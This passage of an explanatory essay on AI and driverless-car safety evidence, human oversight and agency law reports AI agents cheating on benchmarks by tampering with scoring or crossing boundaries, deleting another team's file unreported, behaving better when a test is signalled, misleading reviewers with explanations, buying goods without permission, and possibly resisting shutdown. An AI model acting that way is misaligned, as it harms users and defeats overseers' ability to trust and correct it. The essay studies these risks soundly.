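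These reductions are too large to dismiss as measurement error, and insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. However, Waymo conducted the first study and supplied data for the second. Both studies cover one company in the United States, and their human benchmark is closer to the average driver than to a careful and competent one. According to the consultation, one operator also compares its system with an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted, which is closer to the British standard.

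The record shows much less about deaths. At the rate used in the RAND study, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths on average over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death. The mileage is about a fifth of RAND's 275 million, so even a record with no deaths would not rule out a death rate nearly five times the human one.

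The figures also stop before Waymo's problems on freeways in 2026, when its cars drove past cones into closed lanes. A good average can hide this kind of fault, because roadworks make up a small share of all miles and most such errors injure nobody. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be unfit for a particular kind of road, which is a reason to grant permission for each kind separately.

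### The safety case

No single number can establish that a hazardous system is safe enough, so developers usually have to assemble different kinds of evidence into a safety case. The UN driving regulation requires a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about safety that could be false. The evidence consists of test results, records and analyses, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

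Take a city shuttle whose operational limits allow nothing worse than light rain. One small part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle does not carry on driving in heavy rain |
| Argument | A sensor detects heavy rain before the cameras lose sight of pedestrians, and the shuttle then stops clear of traffic |
| Evidence on detection | 3,000 trials under sprinklers, with no missed detections |
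| Evidence on stopping | 200 stops on a wet track, none of them in a traffic lane |
| Known doubts | The sensor was clean in every trial, and sprinklers do not imitate spray from lorries |

By the 3/n rule, the evidence is weaker for stopping than for detection. The sprinkler trials put the rate of missed detections at no more than 0.1%, but the track tests allow for up to 1.5% of stops to go wrong. If the fleet encounters heavy rain 400 times a year, the evidence is consistent with a missed detection every two or three years and six bad stops every year. The developer would do better to test more stops than to repeat the sprinkler trials. A reviewer who saw only the total of 3,200 successful trials would miss the weaker evidence for stopping.

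The argument also has to hold outside the test site. If a dirty sensor detects rain late, the 3,000 trials support only a claim about clean sensors. The developer must then test dirty sensors too, or show that staff clean the sensors every morning.

The main danger is that the people who write a safety case already believe the system is safe and look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the relevant dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for some thirty years. They made the mistake London and Danks describe, treating a long record as proof of safety against hazards it had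 barely tested.

Several respondents to the British government worried that the proposed approach to driverless cars relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, with less independent scrutiny than new medicines or even learner drivers receive. One protection is to have the developer state in advance which result would defeat each claim. Another is to pay an independent team to look for that result, for instance by running a driverless shuttle behind lorries on a wet day. The team needs access to the vehicle as well as the safety case, because a well-written safety case may still be wrong about how the vehicle behaves on the road.

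### What tests show about general-purpose agents

A general-purpose agent has no single human counterpart. The obvious comparison is a shop assistant when it orders groceries and an accountant when it prepares tax returns. Developers also find it hard to define a representative day's work for such an agent. But they can run thousands of tests at once, without waiting years to accumulate test miles as developers of self-driving cars do.

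Tests can check whether an agent cheats. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with results for 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

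OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Differences this large are useful to anyone choosing a model, but even the best rate adds up quickly. If each run is independent and has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in n runs is 1 − 0.992ⁿ:

| Runs | Expected cases at 0.8% | Chance of at least one | Expected cases at 62.8% |
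|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 8% | 6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 55% | 63 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 99.97% | 628 |
| 10,000 | 80 | Almost certain | 6,280 |

If the café chain's agent did 40 jobs a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat on about 117 of its 14,600 jobs each year.

### Why test rates are not field rates

The actual number of cases will probably not be exactly 117, because the rate depends on which scenarios the testers chose. Gray Swan averages the results of its 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as an agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. The first agent would be a much bigger problem for a deployer whose work resembled the one bad scenario. Gray Swan put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,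 reports a rate of about 10% for the same model on a different set of tests, with most of the cheating in just two environments.

Tests for cheating can overstate how often AI agents do it, because the tests have to offer an opportunity to cheat and many real jobs offer none. An agent that books a meeting room has little to gain from a shortcut, so it may cheat far less often at work than in the test.

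Tests can also understate the risk if a model behaves better when it has reason to think it is being tested. In one environment that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the instructions opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative, after a couple of days' work. Because the prompt revealed the test, they also don't measure how often the model recognises one unaided. Still, a regulator can't assume that good behaviour in a recognisable test will continue in ordinary use. An emissions test has the same weakness if a car's software can detect the test bench.

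Testers miss some cases too. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in the records of its own evaluations, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some instances. Reviewers can also be misled. At first peralice thought the software grading Fable 5.2 had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, because Fable's explanations seemed convincing. On closer inspection, the numbers in the explanations did not match those in the code.

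Records of real incidents avoid the problem of artificial settings, but they can't establish how often agents misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. These cases prove that such behaviour happens in practice, but nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many similar cases went unnoticed.

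It is also doubtful that failures are independent. Ten thousand runs of one model are more like one employee copied ten thousand times than ten thousand different employees. If a certain kind of invoice leads the model to take a shortcut, it may do so at every company that receives one on the same day. The expected number of failures is the same as if they were independent, but failures that happen together are much harder to correct.

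### Evidence for each claim

A safety case for an agent is still possible despite these problems, but its claims have to be narrow. The café chain could show convincingly that its agent cannot place an order above £5,000. The purchasing system enforces that cap, so the chain can send oversized orders directly to the system and check that it rejects them. This evidence doesn't depend on how often the agent cheats or whether it can recognise a test. The claim that the agent never shows one supplier's quote to another is much harder to support, because it depends on the agent's behaviour. The chain would need either many realistic trials or a technical barrier to sharing quotes, which it could test directly, as it does the order cap.

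The number of trials needed depends on the harm. Suppose a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year wants to let an agent set doses, and will tolerate no more than two serious errors a year. That is a rate of one in 10,000, so by the 3/n rule the hospital needs 30,000 cases without a serious error, drawn from the same mix of patients. It could collect them in eighteen months while doctors still checked every dose, but the count would be reliable only if the doctors noticed the agent's mistakes.

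## Does human oversight keep control in human hands?

The hospital's plan works only if doctors notice the agent's mistakes. Many laws rest on a similar assumption, because they allow delegation only if a person oversees the system. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, monitor, correct or stop a system in time to affect the outcome.

### Before, during and after

The manager of the café chain could approve each order before the agent places it, watch the orders go out and cancel any that look wrong, or set a monthly budget and review the purchases at the end of the month. Approval can stop any bad order, but the manager has to make a decision on every one. Monitoring takes less work, but the manager has to notice a problem while there is still time to cancel. A monthly review can reveal a pattern that no single order shows, such as a supplier's gradual price increases, but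 by then the cafés may have used the goods.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that overseeing an agent requires steering beforehand, monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking only the finished product is not enough, because AI systems make errors in patterns that such checks miss.

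Most companies still give their agents little autonomy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Users tend to allow more autonomy as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%, according to a summary by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving its actions to monitoring them.

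### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes oversight a design requirement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must supply a system that enables the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
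- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Under the EU AI Act, human oversight measures for a high-risk system must match its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

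These articles cover much of what an overseer needs. A doctor checking an agent's dose needs the patient's chart as well as the agent's summary, enough pharmacology to spot an error, and the power to refuse. But the doctor also needs time to open the chart and a reason to disagree, which is missing if the hospital reprimands doctors who delay discharges. Article 14 does not limit how many decisions one person may review or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

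### When the machine is wrong

Some of the starkest evidence of automation bias comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product with so many errors would probably lose its users' trust, so the figures do not predict error rates in a clinic.

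Teaching people about automation bias does not eliminate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias is therefore a weak protection by itself.

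General-purpose agents are harder to check because they produce work that looks complete. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect, and the instructions warned that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 affected tasks (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

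Seeing the agent fail made participants more vigilant only briefly, if at all. They caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after they saw the agent's code fail a test, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. Some received grades from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. Others received grades from one that favoured men and Germans, along with a warning from the researchers that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.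 The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, though following the advice would have earned most of them more money. The biased system still shifted their choices against women and Italians.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they represented their employer's perspective, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They had little reason to overrule the machine, although they had the authority to do so.

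Other studies found automation bias to be less common. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) showed it in about 7% of cases and were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. A regulator therefore can't assume that people reviewing bank loan decisions will catch AI errors at the same rate as people in radiology.

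### How long a reviewer has

In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it took to repair the code, so giving everyone 10.8 minutes would not guarantee success. As a rough guide, suppose that a reviewer spends seven hours a day on similar work:

| Decisions a day | Time for each with one reviewer | Reviewers needed at 10.8 minutes each |
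|---|---|---|
| 35 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 70 | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 700 | 36 seconds | 18 |
| 7,000 | 3.6 seconds | 180 |

At 70 decisions a day, a lone reviewer already has only about as much time for each as participants spent when they missed the defect. At 7,000, the reviewer can barely read each request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it.

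Reviewers also become less vigilant as they handle more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative. Real users may therefore do better, although they approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use.

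More requests for approval can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous and scattered evenly. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a person who reviews all 1,000 would stop about 0.6 dangerous requests a day on average. If a filter passed on only the 40 most suspicious requests, including eight of the ten dangerous ones, the same person would stop about 1.4, though most of the dangerous requests would get through either way.

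### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that officials be able to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. People mostly cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them, and the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms because a human reviewer gives false reassurance. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who approved the decision. Green argues that better explanations and training do not reliably solve these problems. Green would instead require an agency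 to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could proceed.

The later experiments mostly support Green's first criticism, although they also show that performance varies considerably with the task. The second is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether an agency would have rejected an algorithm if the law had not let it add a reviewer. Green's remedy, which does not depend on the answer, is to make the agency prove that oversight works, just as a developer has to prove that a car can stop.

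### The crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg's death in March 2018 shows how blame can fall on an overseer. Uber's test car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019). At 39 miles per hour, the car was then about 98 metres away. In Chesterman's account, the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle whose path it could not predict. By the time it determined that the car needed emergency braking, only about 23 metres remained.

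Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to brake in an emergency, and had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Volvo ran 20 simulations with its system working, and the car avoided the crash in 17 of them, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. Vasquez reached for the wheel just before the impact and braked about a second after it.

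The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of safety drivers and its lack of measures against their complacency. The board's chair called the collision "the last link in a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

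Only Vasquez, the human operator, faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was at fault for watching a screen, but Uber had created a job that people do badly. Chesterman describes the backup driver as satisfying a "legal fiction" that the car has a driver, since people whose hands are off the wheel rarely stay attentive for long. Vasquez had the authority to brake and knew how, but had no warning and no task that would have kept attention on the road. An alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have given even a distracted driver some chance to react.

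### Why blame stays with the pilot

Uber's case follows an older pattern. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang trace the history of the autopilot in American aviation. Autopilots gradually took over much of the flying, but courts and investigators continued to hold the pilot responsible. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), for example, a military plane on autopilot collided with a small private aircraft. The court held that the people in charge of a plane under "robot control" still had to keep a constant lookout.

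Elish later coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a similar problem for social workers who use software to assess risks to children. Critics say they ignored the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, but they are also blamed if they follow the software and it discriminates.

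Holding pilots responsible can be fair. Airline pilots train for years, have instruments that show what the aircraft is doing, and can disconnect the autopilot. Their responsibility also gives them a reason to pay attention. It becomes unjust to hold them responsible when designers take away their information or practical control, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, and the law leaves their duty unchanged.

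### Transport and defence

Firlej and Taeihagh compare two American answers to this problem in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2021). In transport, much of the expected benefit comes from removing the driver, and in 2018 the Department of Transportation announced it would no longer assume that a driver is human. In defence, officials feared losing control of life-and-death decisions, so a 2012 Pentagon directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

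The difference makes sense because the human has a different purpose in each field. A driver is there mainly to prevent crashes, so the case for keeping one weakens if software crashes less. Many people want a human to judge whether to kill, even if a machine would identify targets more accurately, because they think somebody should be responsible for the choice. However, "appropriate" judgement need not mean that a person approves each strike, so the directive leaves open how much control the human has.

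Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct from indirect human control. A robotaxi has no human driver, but people still design it, test it and decide where it may go. Ending the pretence that a human is driving can make responsibility clearer, provided the law assigns the driver's duties to someone else. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does this by giving the user-in-charge immunity from most prosecutions over how the car drives itself and placing duties on the company responsible for the self-driving system.

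### Making oversight work

Oversight can improve results when reviewers know the subject and have time to think. In a randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI model's responses. They identified most of these fabrications, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also cites several systems in which agents working with people outperformed fully autonomous ones.

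Better design can direct the reviewer's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with the help of ChatGPT, which gave wrong advice on three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic-light signal that combined ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. Design can also make people commit themselves first, as in Htin's example of a court system that requires judges to enter their reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score.

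How often people reject an AI system's requests also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A person can judge whether a plan makes sense more easily than whether the fortieth command in a row is dangerous, though the plans may simply be worse or easier to disagree with.

A second check helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the automated check's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a tired person to a good filter may therefore achieve very little. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes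 changes themselves, which is reasonable if such changes are rare enough to get proper attention.

Reviewers can also save attention by checking only a sample of decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the 3/n rule implies that a perfect reviewer must check about 300 to be 95% sure of finding an error, while a reviewer who spots only 40% of errors must check about 750. Sampling suits decisions that can be reversed, such as café orders that the chain can cancel, but it doesn't protect a patient who takes a wrong dose before anyone reviews it.

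### A safeguard or someone to blame

A deployer can test whether oversight works by planting known errors in the reviewers' usual work, with a safeguard to stop those errors taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the hospital's agent makes a serious dosing error in one discharge out of 1,000, or 20 a year. The hospital tolerates two a year reaching patients, so its doctors have to catch 90%. If they caught only 39%, like the participants in the programming experiment, about 12 would reach patients. To stay within its limit, the hospital would then need an agent that made no more than about three serious errors a year before review.

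Human oversight is a safeguard if tests show that reviewers catch enough errors under their normal workload, and if they can still stop the harm when they do. A regulator could require the deployer to run these tests, limit each reviewer's workload accordingly and protect staff who overrule the machine in good faith. If the deployer cannot show that its reviewers make a difference, their sign-off mainly serves to determine who is blamed. The law should then treat the decision as the machine's and hold the organisations behind it responsible. Reviewers should be personally blamed only if they had a real chance to prevent the harm and carelessly failed to do so.

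## Can the law treat a machine as an agent acting for someone?

Holding an organisation responsible for a machine's decision requires a legal rule that connects the organisation to the decision. Such rules have existed for human agents for centuries. Agency law determines, for example, when a company must honour a contract that its purchasing agent signed, and what the agent owes the company.

### How agency works between people

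The standard American summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. English law is broadly similar. Agency usually also involves a third party, such as a supplier.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has permitted, including things the principal never spelled out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes a manager who, at 3 p.m., gives an assistant an urgent document that must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant chooses a courier that costs $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The manager never mentioned a price, but the assistant probably had authority, because a reasonable person in that position would have thought the manager cared most about speed.

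*Apparent authority* depends on what the third party could reasonably believe. If a company calls somebody its head buyer, suppliers may assume this person can place the orders head buyers usually place, even if the board has privately set a lower limit. The belief has to come from something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming it.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The act then binds the principal as if the agent had been authorised from the start. Keeping goods while knowing how the agent bought them can count as approval.

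Agents owe their principals three main duties. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit, without taking secret profits or helping a rival. Care means using the skill that similar agents normally have, or more if the agent is an expert. Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority given. In return, the principal covers the agent's authorised costs and is responsible to outsiders for the agent's authorised acts. The principal is also liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising the agent.

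### What economists add

Economists study the same relationship as the *principal-agent problem*. The agent knows more than the principal about its own ability before it gets the job and, afterwards, about how well it did the work. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) combines this account with agency law to ask how far either can be used to govern AI.

Incentives and monitoring narrow the gap. Suppose an agent can gain g by betraying the principal, who detects a betrayal with probability p and then imposes a penalty worth F. Honesty pays if

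p × F > g

If a supplier offers a café chain's human buyer a £200 bribe and the chain audits one order in ten, the penalty must cost the buyer more than £2,000 to deter them. Losing the job would normally be enough.

The gap in knowledge also exists with software. The chain cannot know how well a purchasing agent will handle a shortage until one occurs, and may never learn that the agent missed a better quote. Instructions are also incomplete. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't say which customers it may target or how it may market to them. A human agent would have to infer reasonable limits or ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often.

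Unlike a human agent, an AI agent with no money, job or reputation has nothing to lose, so no penalty can deter it, however large. Developers could program an agent to value its own money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Penalties can still work on the company behind the agent, if that company can change how the agent behaves.

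Kolt also argues that human agents tend to fail through disloyalty and AI agents through incompetence. Recent evidence complicates that contrast. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's tests was competent enough to reach its goal and had nothing to gain from disloyalty, but it ignored something the user cared about and had not mentioned.

### Where agency law breaks down

Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person or an organisation with legal capacity, and must consent to the role. Software has no legal capacity and cannot consent. Strictly speaking, an AI agent is therefore a tool, as DeMott maintains, and agency law applies to it only by analogy.

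The analogy between software and a human agent is weakest when something goes wrong, because two rules that hold human agents responsible do not affect software. A human agent who exceeds the principal's instructions may have to compensate the principal. An agent who hides the principal's existence becomes a party to the contract, which is a good reason to disclose it.

A principal's liability for harm that an agent does to outsiders often depends on how much the principal controls the agent's work. Kolt quotes Oliver's warning that, if courts applied this rule to AI, companies could reduce their liability by supervising their systems less.

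Kolt therefore proposes new arrangements based on three principles. *Inclusivity* means that agents should take account of people other than their users. *Visibility* requires identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. *Liability* should fall on those best able to prevent the harm and pay for it, whether they designed, deployed or used the agent.

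Visibility is the easiest of these to put into law, while inclusivity is much vaguer. Desai and Riedl object that an agent serving many interests needs a way to determine which one prevails when they conflict. Agency law partly answers this, since an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. A shopping agent could seek the best price for its user without breaking consumer law, but that limit would not settle whether it should prefer the supplier with the smaller carbon footprint.

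### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot falsely accuses a senator of a crime, a court may find that the chatbot had no state of mind, and the senator's claim could fail.

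Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to apply legal rules that depend on intention to AI programs. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they could ignore intention and apply an objective standard, such as whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care. The law already does both with people and companies. For example, it holds careless drivers liable even if they had good intentions.

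The law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind because a stricter rule could frighten people out of speaking or acting freely. Ayres and Balkin point out that today's programs have no such freedom to protect. They also hold that nobody should get a "reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". That rule would prevent the abuse Oliver fears, in which a company escapes a duty by giving the work to a less supervised machine.

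Desai and Riedl object that attributing intentions to software encourages people to see it as more human than it is, though they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin ultimately place responsibility on people. The objective standard avoids this problem, but a company can take every reasonable precaution and still release an agent that makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 tasks. Under a negligence rule, the victim of that mistake would recover nothing.

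*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes keeping the question of intention but answering it separately for each legal purpose, using a list of factors. This is more flexible, but companies would find it harder to predict the result.

### Discipline through software

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, think legal scholars underestimate how much control software already provides. An AI agent acts on the world largely through *application programming interfaces* (APIs), which are set formats for one program's requests to another. A shop's API might require a product code, an address and valid card details, and it will reject a request that is missing one of them.

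Desai and Riedl give the example of a historian who asks an agent to buy works on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have bid up to $24 million. The card company's system declines the charge because it exceeds the historian's credit limit, so the purchase fails without anyone having to threaten the agent with a penalty. They call such controls "arguably stronger than" the law's methods for disciplining people, because a person can choose to disobey an instruction but a program cannot spend money that the card company refuses to release.

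The example depends on the mistake being enormous. A card with a £10,000 limit would not stop a £5,000 error, and smaller errors are even harder to block. Desai and Riedl mention a journalist whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking first. OpenAI had designed the agent to seek permission for significant actions, but the journalist learned of the purchase from a card alert.

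APIs also offer less protection when an agent uses its owner's password and operates a web browser as a person would. The shop may not know that software is placing the order. In March 2026, a US court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser to shop on Amazon while concealing that an agent was involved. Desai and Riedl propose training agents to disclose what they are, so that sellers can refuse those that cause too many returns and disputed payments. A provider loses business if shops turn its agents away.

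These controls prevent some bad transactions. When one gets through, a court still has to decide who pays for it.

### The £500 limit and the £5,000 order

Suppose the café chain tells its purchasing agent to spend no more than £500 on an order without the manager's approval. This limit appears only in the agent's instructions, not in the chain's purchasing system. The agent then orders £5,000 of coffee beans without asking anyone.

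The agent had no actual authority to place the order, because the instruction was clear. If the agent were a human buyer, the result would depend on apparent authority, and therefore on what the supplier could see. The supplier saw an order from the chain's usual account, with the correct login and delivery address, but could not see the agent's instructions.

| What the supplier knew or saw | Must the chain pay? |
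|---|---|
| The chain had paid for several orders of about £5,000 from the same account | Probably yes: the chain made such orders look normal |
| The chain had told its suppliers that orders above £500 need the manager's signature, and this one had none | Probably not: the supplier knew of the limit |
| No limit, but every earlier order was below £500 | Uncertain: a court would ask whether a reasonable supplier would have checked |
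| No limit, and the manager learned of the order but served the coffee anyway | Probably yes: the chain ratified the order |

A court that regarded the agent as a tool would reach similar results by different reasoning. It would treat the order as the chain's own message, as if an employee had typed 100 sacks instead of 10. Courts usually judge a contract by what each side's words and conduct would reasonably mean to the other, so the chain could not avoid the contract by proving that nobody wanted so much coffee. But a supplier who knew the order was a mistake generally could not enforce it. Ayres and Balkin also say that a principal cannot plead ignorance of what its AI was doing, and they cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed its terms.

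The main difference between a human buyer and software is who can be held liable afterwards. If the chain has to pay, it could in principle recover its loss from a human buyer who disobeyed instructions. With software, it can only turn to the agent's provider, whose terms of service will probably disclaim responsibility for mistakes. If the chain does not have to pay, the supplier may be left with beans it roasted to order. The supplier could normally sue a human who had falsely claimed to have authority, but it cannot sue a program.

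If a chain's AI agent places a £5,000 order despite a £500 limit, making the chain pay is a sensible starting point, because the chain could have enforced the limit in its purchasing system and the supplier had no way to discover it. The answer should change if the supplier's system received the limit and ignored it. A regulator could require agents' orders to state their spending authority in a form that the seller's software can read. The supplier's system could then reject the order before either firm lost anything.

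Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person. They are promoting their own system, but the gap they describe is real, since a stolen password also gives technical permission without valid authority.

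### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot indicated that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

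Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The correct policy appeared on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

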